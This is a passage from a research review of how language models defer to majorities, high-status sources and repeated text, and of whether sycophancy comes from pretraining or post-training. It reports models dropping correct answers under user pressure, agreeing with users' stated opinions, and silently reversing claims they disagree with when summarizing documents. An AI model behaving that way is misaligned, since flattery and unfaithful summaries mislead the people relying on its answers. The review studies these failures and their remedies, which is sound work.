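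GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed majorities when the letters stood for opinions, but this was not due to an inability to count. When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a list of 51, it was right 95% of the time. This result is less informative about the models that conformed strongly. They may have treated the question about opinions as a counting task, since they had little to go on besides two meaningless letters and a list of supporters.

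Llama 3 70B's curve also changed greatly under two of the five prompt wordings, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed much the same. Because each supporter added another "k" or "z" to the prompt, the experiment cannot distinguish whether a model was responding to people or copying tokens. In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls the set-up "deliberately minimal: two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer".

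### Response curves when the model has a preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the measurement with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as gun control and gun rights, but a few were trivial, such as cats and dogs. To allow for a model's own preference, they added a term, h, to the formula:

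P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

h is positive when the model is biased toward the option and negative when it is biased toward the rival. If β is 2 and h is 0.3, the model will choose the option 77% of the time when the group is evenly split, and 50% of the time when only 35% of the group supports it. Both figures are above the diagonal, but at 35% support the model follows the majority less than in proportion to its size, because it is biased toward the minority's option. Comparing the raw curve with the diagonal would therefore confuse content bias with conformity. The slope, β, better measures how strongly the model responds to the level of support in the group.

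In the study, over 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini had both a β above 1 and a preference weak enough for a majority to overcome. These figures exclude pairs with a β above 1 but a stronger preference, so the total share with a β above 1 must be at least as large. The S-shape persisted under five wordings of the prompt, and the curves overlapped closely at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If low temperature had created the slope, the curve would have been about five times as steep at 0.1 as at 0.5.

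β fell in larger groups in the earlier study, but in this one it stayed about the same or rose slightly in the three models that the researchers tested in groups of 20 to 500 members. Those models' own preferences tended to weaken as the groups grew. The researchers estimated these preferences from answers the models gave in a group, not from answers they gave alone.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, assigned the model an opinion instead of measuring one. In each prompt, they told the model that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" to a question, for example about green energy, and then gave the percentage of its ten peers who disagreed, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Stating a percentage avoids repeating the popular answer. They ran their main model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, at a temperature of 1.

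The curves were S-shaped, but the steep part was not always at 50%. On green energy, the share of peers who had to disagree before Gemini changed its answer half the time ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on the type of question and its starting answer. When the majority against it was small, Gemini therefore switched less often than it would have under proportional copying. Confident participants in Morgan and colleagues' experiment similarly often kept their own answer against a large majority.

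GPT-4o mini changed its answer half the time when only 40–50% of its peers disagreed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret this as the model being more susceptible to peer pressure, but a model isn't following the majority when it drops an answer that most of its peers share. The prompt may have assigned it an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given, or the instruction to take its peers' responses into account may have acted as a hint to change.

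These full curves all concern arbitrary choices or opinions, and the evidence for questions with a correct answer covers only parts of the curve. Bellina and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 32B on the color task with groups in which 100%, 80% or 50% of the participants were wrong. Conformity was much lower at 80% than at 100% and almost disappeared at 50%. Unbiased copying would have produced the wrong answer half the time in the evenly split group, so the model was evidently relying on the image.

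Weng and colleagues also had some of the six participants disagree with the rest. Bito and colleagues summarise the result as a sign that larger majorities may increase conformity. But in the Trust protocol, the participants who gave the right answer in the final round had been wrong in the earlier ones, so the model had a reason other than their number to discount them.

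## What happens when status and number point to different answers?

Schuster and colleagues showed models a claim from a government agency and a conflicting claim from two social media users. The models chose the users' claim if it appeared twice in the prompt, even when the same user had posted it both times. Repetition therefore mattered more than the agency's status or the number of people who disagreed with it.

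### Ranking invented sources

Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional people, organizations, buildings and other entities from an existing dataset. They changed one fact at a time, such as a person's nationality, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. There was no right answer for a model to have learned in training. They also invented the sources, so that no real newspaper's reputation would affect the results. The sources were newspapers, government agencies, people with common American names, and social media users such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

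Each prompt contained two tables of facts that disagreed on one point, followed by a multiple-choice question about it. The researchers gave these prompts to 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and read off the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favor an answer for its position. Their preference score is

S = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

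where A is the answer in one source's table. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs the rival answer, the score is 20 percentage points in the agency's favor. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for the answer itself.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one labeled "No source available". Eleven ranked governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put governments first. Eleven models also kept their ranking when given the option to answer that the question could not be settled. Most models seldom chose that option, although it was correct.

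This ranking is not clear evidence of prestige bias because some of the invented agencies were, for example, civil registries, which should know a person's date of birth. The models' preference for popular newspapers and accounts is somewhat better evidence, since popularity is a weaker sign of what a source knows. Individuals' personal traits had only weak effects, with most models slightly preferring women, older people and people with academic titles. Academic titles may have mattered less than expert labels do on exam questions because a doctorate does little to help someone know where a fictional company has its headquarters. Schuster and colleagues cite human studies in which people, by contrast, found men more credible than women.

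Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to learn these preferences. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference matched the model's behavior but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it was the opposite of the model's behavior.

### A second supporter or a second copy

Schuster and colleagues then pitted one government source against social media users in three ways. The table shows how much the average preference score changed from the baseline of one agency against one user.

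| How the prompt presented the users' answer | Average change |
|---|---|
| One table, headed by two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |

The models still preferred the government's answer when a single table named two users in its heading, but all the models preferred the users' answer when the table appeared twice.

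A second copy of the table changed the score much more than a second supporter did. Adding a second user changed the score by 6.2 points when the table appeared once, and by only about 4 more when it appeared twice. Adding a second copy changed it by roughly 30 points, whether or not a new user had posted it. A model that counted supporters would have responded to a second user but not to the same user repeating the table. Schuster and colleagues call this preference for repeated information repetition bias. Two copies of an anonymous table also usually beat one table with a named source.

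A second name in a heading is easier to overlook than a second table, so the experiment may understate how much models respond to supporters. It also tested only majorities of two to one. Even so, it casts doubt on experiments that write out the same answer once for every group member, because some of the apparent conformity in them could be repetition bias.

Token copying would explain the pattern, but the second table also added another document. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the number of documents alone in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They presented the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or split across four, without repeating anything. Splitting the evidence raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. The effect remained when the two prompts had the same length and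 number of slots. So part of the repetition bias may come from how many separate documents seem to support an answer.

Schuster and colleagues compare repetition bias to the illusory truth effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen or heard it before. In some experiments, this familiarity outweighed the credibility of the source. The resemblance is loose, because people judge a statement they encountered earlier, whereas the model has both copies in its context.

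### Training a model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to warn the models, and Schuster and colleagues did this by telling them to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. The warning strengthened the models' original preferences. As it should, it reduced the effect of one user repeating a table by more than it reduced the effect of two users agreeing. But in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

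They had more success with fine-tuning. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw only prompts without repetition. The other, the student, also saw versions in which one of the tables appeared twice, and training pushed its answers towards the teacher's by minimizing

L = 0.2 · D(Tᵤ, Sᵤ) + 0.8 · D(Tᵤ, Sᵣ)

Here Tᵤ and Sᵤ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities without repetition, Sᵣ is the student's with repetition, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The larger term trains the student to answer as if it had seen each table once. The smaller term penalizes it for losing its original source preferences.

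The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, but the researchers tested the student on governments and social media users. They also added a prompt about credibility. When a government source was set against a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the student's preference for the government also weakened, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

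In this experiment, deleting the duplicate table would have worked just as well. Schuster and colleagues point out that real documents are harder to deduplicate, and that deduplicating them without considering the source may be inappropriate. They did not test their method on realistic documents.

Their other results also come from a narrow setting. All the prompts were in English, none of the models was at the frontier, and the models had to choose an option without reasoning in writing first. Models do not necessarily handle disagreement better in free-form answers, though. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B answer 100 controversial questions using web pages that disagreed. At least half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Asking for more balanced answers made little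 difference.

### Copies from different outlets

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses this example to explain double-counting and adds an intermediate case, in which two newspapers rely on the same news agency report. They provide better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that investigated separately.

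The intermediate case is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. To test whether language models treat such copies as confirmation, they showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

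| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reports in different words, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets, and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

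The two smaller models were more likely to accept a claim when different outlets carried copies of the same report, and a note explaining that the copies were reprints made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim when it saw identical copies, but it accepted every claim that three outlets reported in different words. Rewording a copied story could therefore be enough to mislead this model.

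Llama 3.2 3B ignored repetition from a single outlet, but in Schuster and colleagues' study, it and all the other models followed a table repeated by a single user. The different tasks may explain this. Schuster and colleagues' models had to pick one of two answers, whereas here a model could reject the claim. A second copy might change which of two answers a model picks without making the claim believable.

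Gemini 2.5 Pro did not discount copies correctly either. It accepted about 64% of the claims when it saw one report, so it should have accepted about the same share when it saw three reprints of one source. Instead, the note made it reject every claim, including true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning.

When the three identical reports carried the names of prestigious news organizations (Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News), Phi-4's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that the same text from three rival organizations may look suspicious.

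Removing copies before the model sees them is more dependable than telling the model about them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues used software to group matching articles and showed the model only the earliest from each group. The four models' acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But the software missed every article that a language model had reworded. A different detector, which checks whether a later article contains new names, figures or quotations, caught 81% to 91% of these rewrites. It caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

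### Newer models and shared evidence

Some frontier models can discount dependent reports almost perfectly if they are told exactly how dependent the reports are. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The errors in a source's three reports ranged from independent to fully dependent, in which case the second and third reports added no information. The prompt included all the numbers needed to calculate the correct probability.

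Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of that probability in all but one or two puzzles. Other models gave dependent reports too much weight. When three agreeing reports were worth only one independent report, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9, Qwen2.5 32B as 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead often just repeated the starting probability in the prompt.

Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. With fully dependent reports, this cut Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But a blanket rule against double-counting can also make a good model worse. When reports from the same source made independent errors, the instruction raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to 0.044, because following it meant discarding useful evidence.

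Real documents rarely state exactly how much they depend on one another. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models respond to dependence when a prompt describes it in words. In scenarios with conflicting reports about matters such as an object's location, they first repeated one report, then had a second person pass on the same observation, and finally gave that person a separate observation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step changed the models' choices.

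| Model | Same report repeated | Second person, same observation | Second person, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

All four models responded most to the separate observation, unlike the models in Schuster and colleagues' study, which responded mainly to copies. Repetition still influenced Claude somewhat, and it moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction from new evidence.

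In another test, Zhang and colleagues varied both the sources' track records and the independence of the reports, which set a competence cue against the number of independent observations. The models weighed the two differently. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 94 points with the track record and by less than 1 point with independence, while GPT-5.4's changed by 11 points with the track record and 70 with independence. A model's sensitivity to independent evidence therefore depends on what else is in the prompt.

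Models can also recognize a relevant fact about a source without using it. Qwen3.8 27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choices. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models could tell that several papers came from the same clinical trial but still gave them too much combined weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that models solving logic puzzles adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

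Explicit instructions can narrow this gap, but not for every cue. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 9B an organized record of the evidence, a separate observation changed its choices by 36 points. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 58 points, but the model still ignored the sources' track records.

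## Do the tendencies come from human text or from later training?

Most of the models in these experiments had been through both text prediction and post-training, so we can't tell from their answers alone which stage made them defer.

One explanation is that models inherit deference from human text, either by imitating people who defer or by learning which sources tend to be right. Another is post-training, where developers often train models on people's ratings of answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic model might also give in to an expert or a group. A third explanation is token copying, in which an answer becomes more likely just because it appears in the prompt.

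| Explanation | Base models | Post-trained models | Models trained on different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Already favor high-status sources and majorities | Keep these preferences unless post-training changes them | Differ, depending on how people in the text defer and which sources are reliable |
| Rewarded agreement | Defer little | Defer more, especially to the user | Defer similarly after the same post-training |
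| Token copying | Favor any answer in the prompt, whoever gives it | Do the same | Differ little if the text is equally repetitive |

If a base model defers, that would count against rewarded agreement, but it would fit both of the other explanations. To separate those two, researchers also have to change the source label while keeping how often the answer appears the same.

### Conformity before and after instruction tuning

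*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each model answered questions alone and then as the last participant in a dialogue, after one to nine others had all given the same wrong answer. For factual questions, the researchers used only those the model had answered correctly alone.

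In all four families, the base model conformed more than the instruction-tuned one. The difference was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small for the other two, whose base models conformed little. This suggests that post-training did not create the tendency.

Models were also more likely to conform on questions where they had been less confident when answering alone. Across the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, instruction-tuned Llama 3 tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate (correlation −0.777). People also rely on others more when a task is hard, but this resemblance is weak evidence that models inherited the tendency from human text, because almost any influence will change an uncertain answer more easily than a certain one.

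Question Distillation, one of two remedies that Zhu and colleagues tried, replaced the earlier participants' separate answers with one sentence saying that they had all chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, although the prompt still said that everyone agreed. The researchers also analyzed one prompt and found that Llama 3 gave most weight to the repeated letter. Both results fit token copying.

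In Devil's Advocate, an extra participant gave a different wrong answer, which also reduced conformity, mainly in the two model families that conformed most. A second wrong answer also helped when Llama 3 was tested on trivia. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model had got right, the base model gave in 63.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 25.2%. When the user also mentioned a second wrong answer, these rates fell to 41.4% and 12.4%.

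### Harder to influence, or just more certain?

A model that rarely changes its answer may be hard to influence, or it may have started with high confidence in that answer. Post-training could therefore reduce switching just by raising models' confidence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately. They defined the lead as

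lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

and the push as the amount by which a suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger. The post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often, although suggestions did not push them less. This could explain at least part of Zhu and colleagues' result.

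De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, which covered 56 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning mainly strengthened a model's preference for the correct answer. This usually made large models more resistant to pressure, but some small ones became less resistant.

Yao and colleagues also varied who made the suggestion and how forcefully. They compared ten pairs of suggestions on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the suggestion that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on its post-trained version. For example, a professor who specialized in the topic had more influence than a stranger who was usually wrong, and a user who insisted on an answer had more influence than the professor.

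This is good evidence that the order comes from pretraining, but most of the ten comparisons tested wording or whether the sentence endorsed an answer at all. Only one compared a credible third party with an unreliable one, and it used competence cues, so it provides little evidence about general standing.

Much of the effect also appeared without any endorsement. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, which fits token copying. In base models, the endorsement multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a further 2.7 or so (about one unit of log-odds). After post-training, this extra factor rose to roughly 7 to 55 (two to four units) in three model families, but barely rose in models built on Llama 3.1. Post-training can therefore greatly strengthen a preference that was weak in the base model.

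Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the tendency begins. They tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and worked examples with wrong answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched to the wrong answer on 11 questions, while the instruction-tuned version did so on about 5,950. The difference was nearly as large in three other model families. Qwen2.5 was the only family whose base model switched more often than its instruction-tuned version.

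These figures count only questions that the model had answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that handled chatbot prompts badly would score low even if it was easy to influence. But Yao and colleagues found that putting base models into a chat format neither created nor removed the effect of suggestions, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained. Gupta and colleagues did find traces of the cues in the base models' activations. The clearest came from the suggested answer, the cue most like those Yao and colleagues used.

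### Is it just sycophancy?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging their results across the three models gives these scores:

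| Measure of sycophancy | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or avoids challenging a user who wants advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two measures came from instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase came during a final stage of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

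The base models' high score on the first measure seems to conflict with another of Yao and colleagues' experiments, in which the user responded to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, whereas post-trained models often dropped answers they had held firmly. The conflict may arise because the objections in Yang and colleagues' test escalated to include justifications and citations, so a model might have changed its answer because of an argument. Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy covers two behaviors: deference to a claim in the prompt, which starts in pretraining, and giving in to an objection, which starts in post-training.

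Prestige bias and conformity are closer to deference to a claim in the prompt, since the professor or group usually speaks before the model answers and isn't the user. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, argue that training a model to please users gives it little reason to agree with third parties. In their experiments with 12 post-trained models, a wrong majority of other AIs raised conformity from 13.3% to 17.4%, while a majority of humans had no clear effect. It would be strange for training to please users to make a model follow other AIs more than people.

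Their argument would be stronger if they had tested base models too. Post-training could also teach a general habit of accepting whatever the prompt contains, whether it comes from the user or a third party. In Bellina and colleagues' experiments, describing the other participants as chatbots reduced conformity, so models don't always prefer AI sources. That preference may depend on telling the model that it belongs to the same group.

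### When post-training works against a source

Post-training can also make a model resist a source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document in each pair made a claim that models tend to agree with, and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked models to summarize each document and measured how much less often the summaries were faithful when the model disagreed with the source.

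All 22 models and training checkpoints were less faithful to the sources they disagreed with, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap usually grew with model size and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models softened a source's claim or refused to summarize it, and others reported the opposite without saying so. The gap was close to zero on subjective questions, where models had no strong belief.

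In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the gap grew from 4 points after instruction tuning to 31 points after preference training. On safety-related topics, the share of its summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%. When Zahraei and colleagues ran their own post-training on an 8-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points and preference training added another 12.1.

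The researchers also changed the training data to find the cause. Removing examples about safety made summaries on safety topics more faithful, by 7.5 points after preference training, but hardly changed the overall gap. Teaching the model to prefer faithful summaries of claims it disagreed with cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Summarizing a claim faithfully is different from deferring to it, since someone can report a claim accurately without believing it. The study also didn't vary the status of the source, so it doesn't measure prestige bias. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training simply makes models more agreeable, because the same training that makes a model give in to a user's objection can also make it override a reputable-looking document.

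### Changing the later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to separate the influence of pretraining from that of instruction tuning. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random settings, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the 12 models this produced. These included the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sounds better than one with "10% mortality".

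Models with the same base had more similar bias profiles than models trained on the same instruction data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if instruction data caused the biases. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where higher is better, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

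The result for the whole set need not apply to each bias in it. The closest to conformity was the bandwagon effect, or adopting beliefs because others do. Its average scores were as follows, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Base model | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| T5 11B | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The results do not group clearly by base model, and chance had a large influence on them. The three training runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 gave scores of 0.02, 0.27 and −0.02. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so even a clear difference between them would not prove that the text was responsible. None of the 32 biases was prestige bias.

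### Models that learned from different text

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, come closest to comparing models trained on different text. They examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, from early pretraining to release. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict they had written as if it were the model's own. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

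In most model lines, this tendency appeared before post-training, but at different times. K2-Horizon had it at the first checkpoint. In OLMo 3 7B, it jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after developers added text containing instructions to the last part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lines, post-training typically raised or lowered it by only 11 points.

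Post-training had much more influence on which stories made a model change its verdict. Huang and Cai tried to predict these changes for the final version of Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for how models responded without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a model with the same base but different post-training. Two models could therefore inherit a similar general tendency to yield but change their verdicts on different stories.

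These comparisons are observational, and the models differ in many ways besides their training text. The experiment involved a single user rather than an expert or a group. Base models are also an imperfect way to study inheritance, because a recent one may have learned deference partly from other chatbots' text. The jump in OLMo 3 coincided with training on text that resembled instruction-tuning data, and Gupta and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter and write some of its pretraining data.

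### Where models and people differ

If models inherited their biases by predicting how people behave, they should respond to the same details as people, and in some ways they do. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more on harder tasks and followed their own group more than outsiders. Conformity was 13.3% without groups. When the researchers told models that they belonged to "Group Blue", a wrong majority from that group raised conformity to 16.4%, while one from "Group Green" lowered it to 4.2%. In a 1990 study of people, the corresponding figures were 32% without groups, 58% for the participant's own group and 8% for outsiders.

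Token copying can't explain this effect of group labels, and the labels don't indicate skill. Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source is human text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

But allies affected models and people differently. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity sharply. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one ally among the seven other participants left the models' average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1% with the ally and 13.3% without. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally. The smaller ones mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when the participants giving the right one were close to a majority or had become one, which looks more like counting answers than being encouraged by an ally.

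When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, even a wrong dissenter reduced conformity, so small differences in the set-up may strongly affect the result.

Other details don't match the human pattern either. De Marez and colleagues found that an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer changed 55% of correct answers, a random person's testimonial changed 46%, and a majority's opinion changed 21%. A conformist learner should give a majority more weight than one random person, although the wording may have made the testimonial more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more when the other participants sounded unsure. Schuster and colleagues found a slight preference for women as sources, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

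These mismatches count against simple inheritance because a model that had learned people's rules of deference should also have learned what weakens deference. The effect of an ally in Asch's experiment, for instance, is well known. More complicated inheritance is still possible, since text records human behavior unevenly and post-training may have altered what the models learned. Testing base models in the same situations would help distinguish these possibilities. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou confirmed that frontier models conform too, but this test is difficult to run on the newest systems because developers have not released the base versions.

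### The decisive experiment

The most direct test would be to pretrain several identical models on different versions of the same text:

- The original text.
- A version without passages in which people change their minds because of who holds a view or how many people hold it.
- A version in which the people in those passages side with the low-status source or the minority instead.

Each version of the training text would need the same facts, length and amount of repetition. Professors would also have to be right equally often in every version; otherwise, the models could differ in what they learn about professors' reliability. Researchers would then test the base models with varied source labels and divided groups, give them all the same post-training, and test them again.

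If models imitate human deference, the bias should shrink in the second model and perhaps reverse in the third. If they learn which sources are reliable or just copy tokens, all three base models should behave alike. If post-training creates the bias, it should be weak in all three base models and then grow by a similar amount in each. A fourth version of the text that changed how often professors were right, but not how people treated them, would show whether models imitate deference or learn which sources are reliable.

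Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text, but called it "costly and unrealistic". Huang and Cai compare their work with seven related studies, none of which ran it. Li and colleagues reversed the preference for newspapers, but they used fine-tuning, and their text didn't show people deferring.

A smaller version may be affordable. Huang and Cai cite a study in which OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, a small fraction of the total. But a very small model might not show the effect, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that only models with at least a billion parameters learned more from reliable sources. Removing deference from the text would also be hard. People often defer without saying so, and a filter that deleted every conversation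 with a doctor would remove medical knowledge along with the deference.

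## When is deference a mistake, and how often do models make it?

Other people's answers are evidence, so a model may be right to defer to an expert or a majority. Deference is a mistake only when the model gives sources more weight than they deserve. We can calculate the right weight with probability theory if we know how reliable the sources are.

### How much weight do sources deserve?

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, A and B, and a source that is right 60% of the time says A. The source would say A 60% of the time if A were true and 40% of the time if B were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, therefore multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In general, a source that is right with probability a multiplies the odds of its answer by a/(1 − a).

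If sources make mistakes independently, we can multiply these factors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several language models, gives a short proof that uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition.

| Sources that say A | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One that is right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three independent 60% sources | 1.5³ = 3.4 | 77% |
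| One expert who is right 80% of the time | 4 | 80% |
| Four independent 60% sources | 1.5⁴ = 5.1 | 84% |
| Three 60% sources, two of which copied the other | 1.5 | 60% |

If an expert who is right 80% of the time contradicts three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, the expert is still more likely to be right, at 54%. If a fourth such source joins the three, their answer becomes more likely, at 56%. But if the 60% sources all copied one another, the expert is more likely to be right however many of them there are. Many language models get this case wrong because they count copies as separate evidence.

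A model's own knowledge counts too. If it is 90% sure of B, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of B. If an expert who is right 80% of the time says A, the odds fall to 9 to 4, so the model should keep its answer but be only 69% sure of it. If a second, independent expert with the same accuracy also says A, the odds become 9 to 16, and the model should switch to A.

The same rule produces an S-shaped response curve. Suppose six out of ten independent 60% sources say A and four say B. Four on each side cancel out, and the remaining two multiply the odds of A by 1.5² = 2.25, which makes its probability 69%. If eight say A, the probability is 92%. Both figures are above the diagonal. For n sources, where m is A's share of them minus B's, the rule becomes

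P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1], with β = (n/2) · ln[a/(1 − a)]

De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to language models' choices, and the preference term they later added, h, corresponds to the starting odds. An S-shaped curve therefore doesn't prove that a model is making an error. Strictly, P is how confident a learner should be in A. A learner who maximized accuracy would always choose the more likely answer, however small the majority, a more extreme response than any S-shaped curve.

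This standard doesn't fit that experiment, because the models chose between two meaningless letters and neither was correct. If there had been a correct answer, the models could look too cautious. Eighty independent sources that were each right 60% of the time would justify a β of about 16, and GPT-4o's was about 2.2 in a group of that size.

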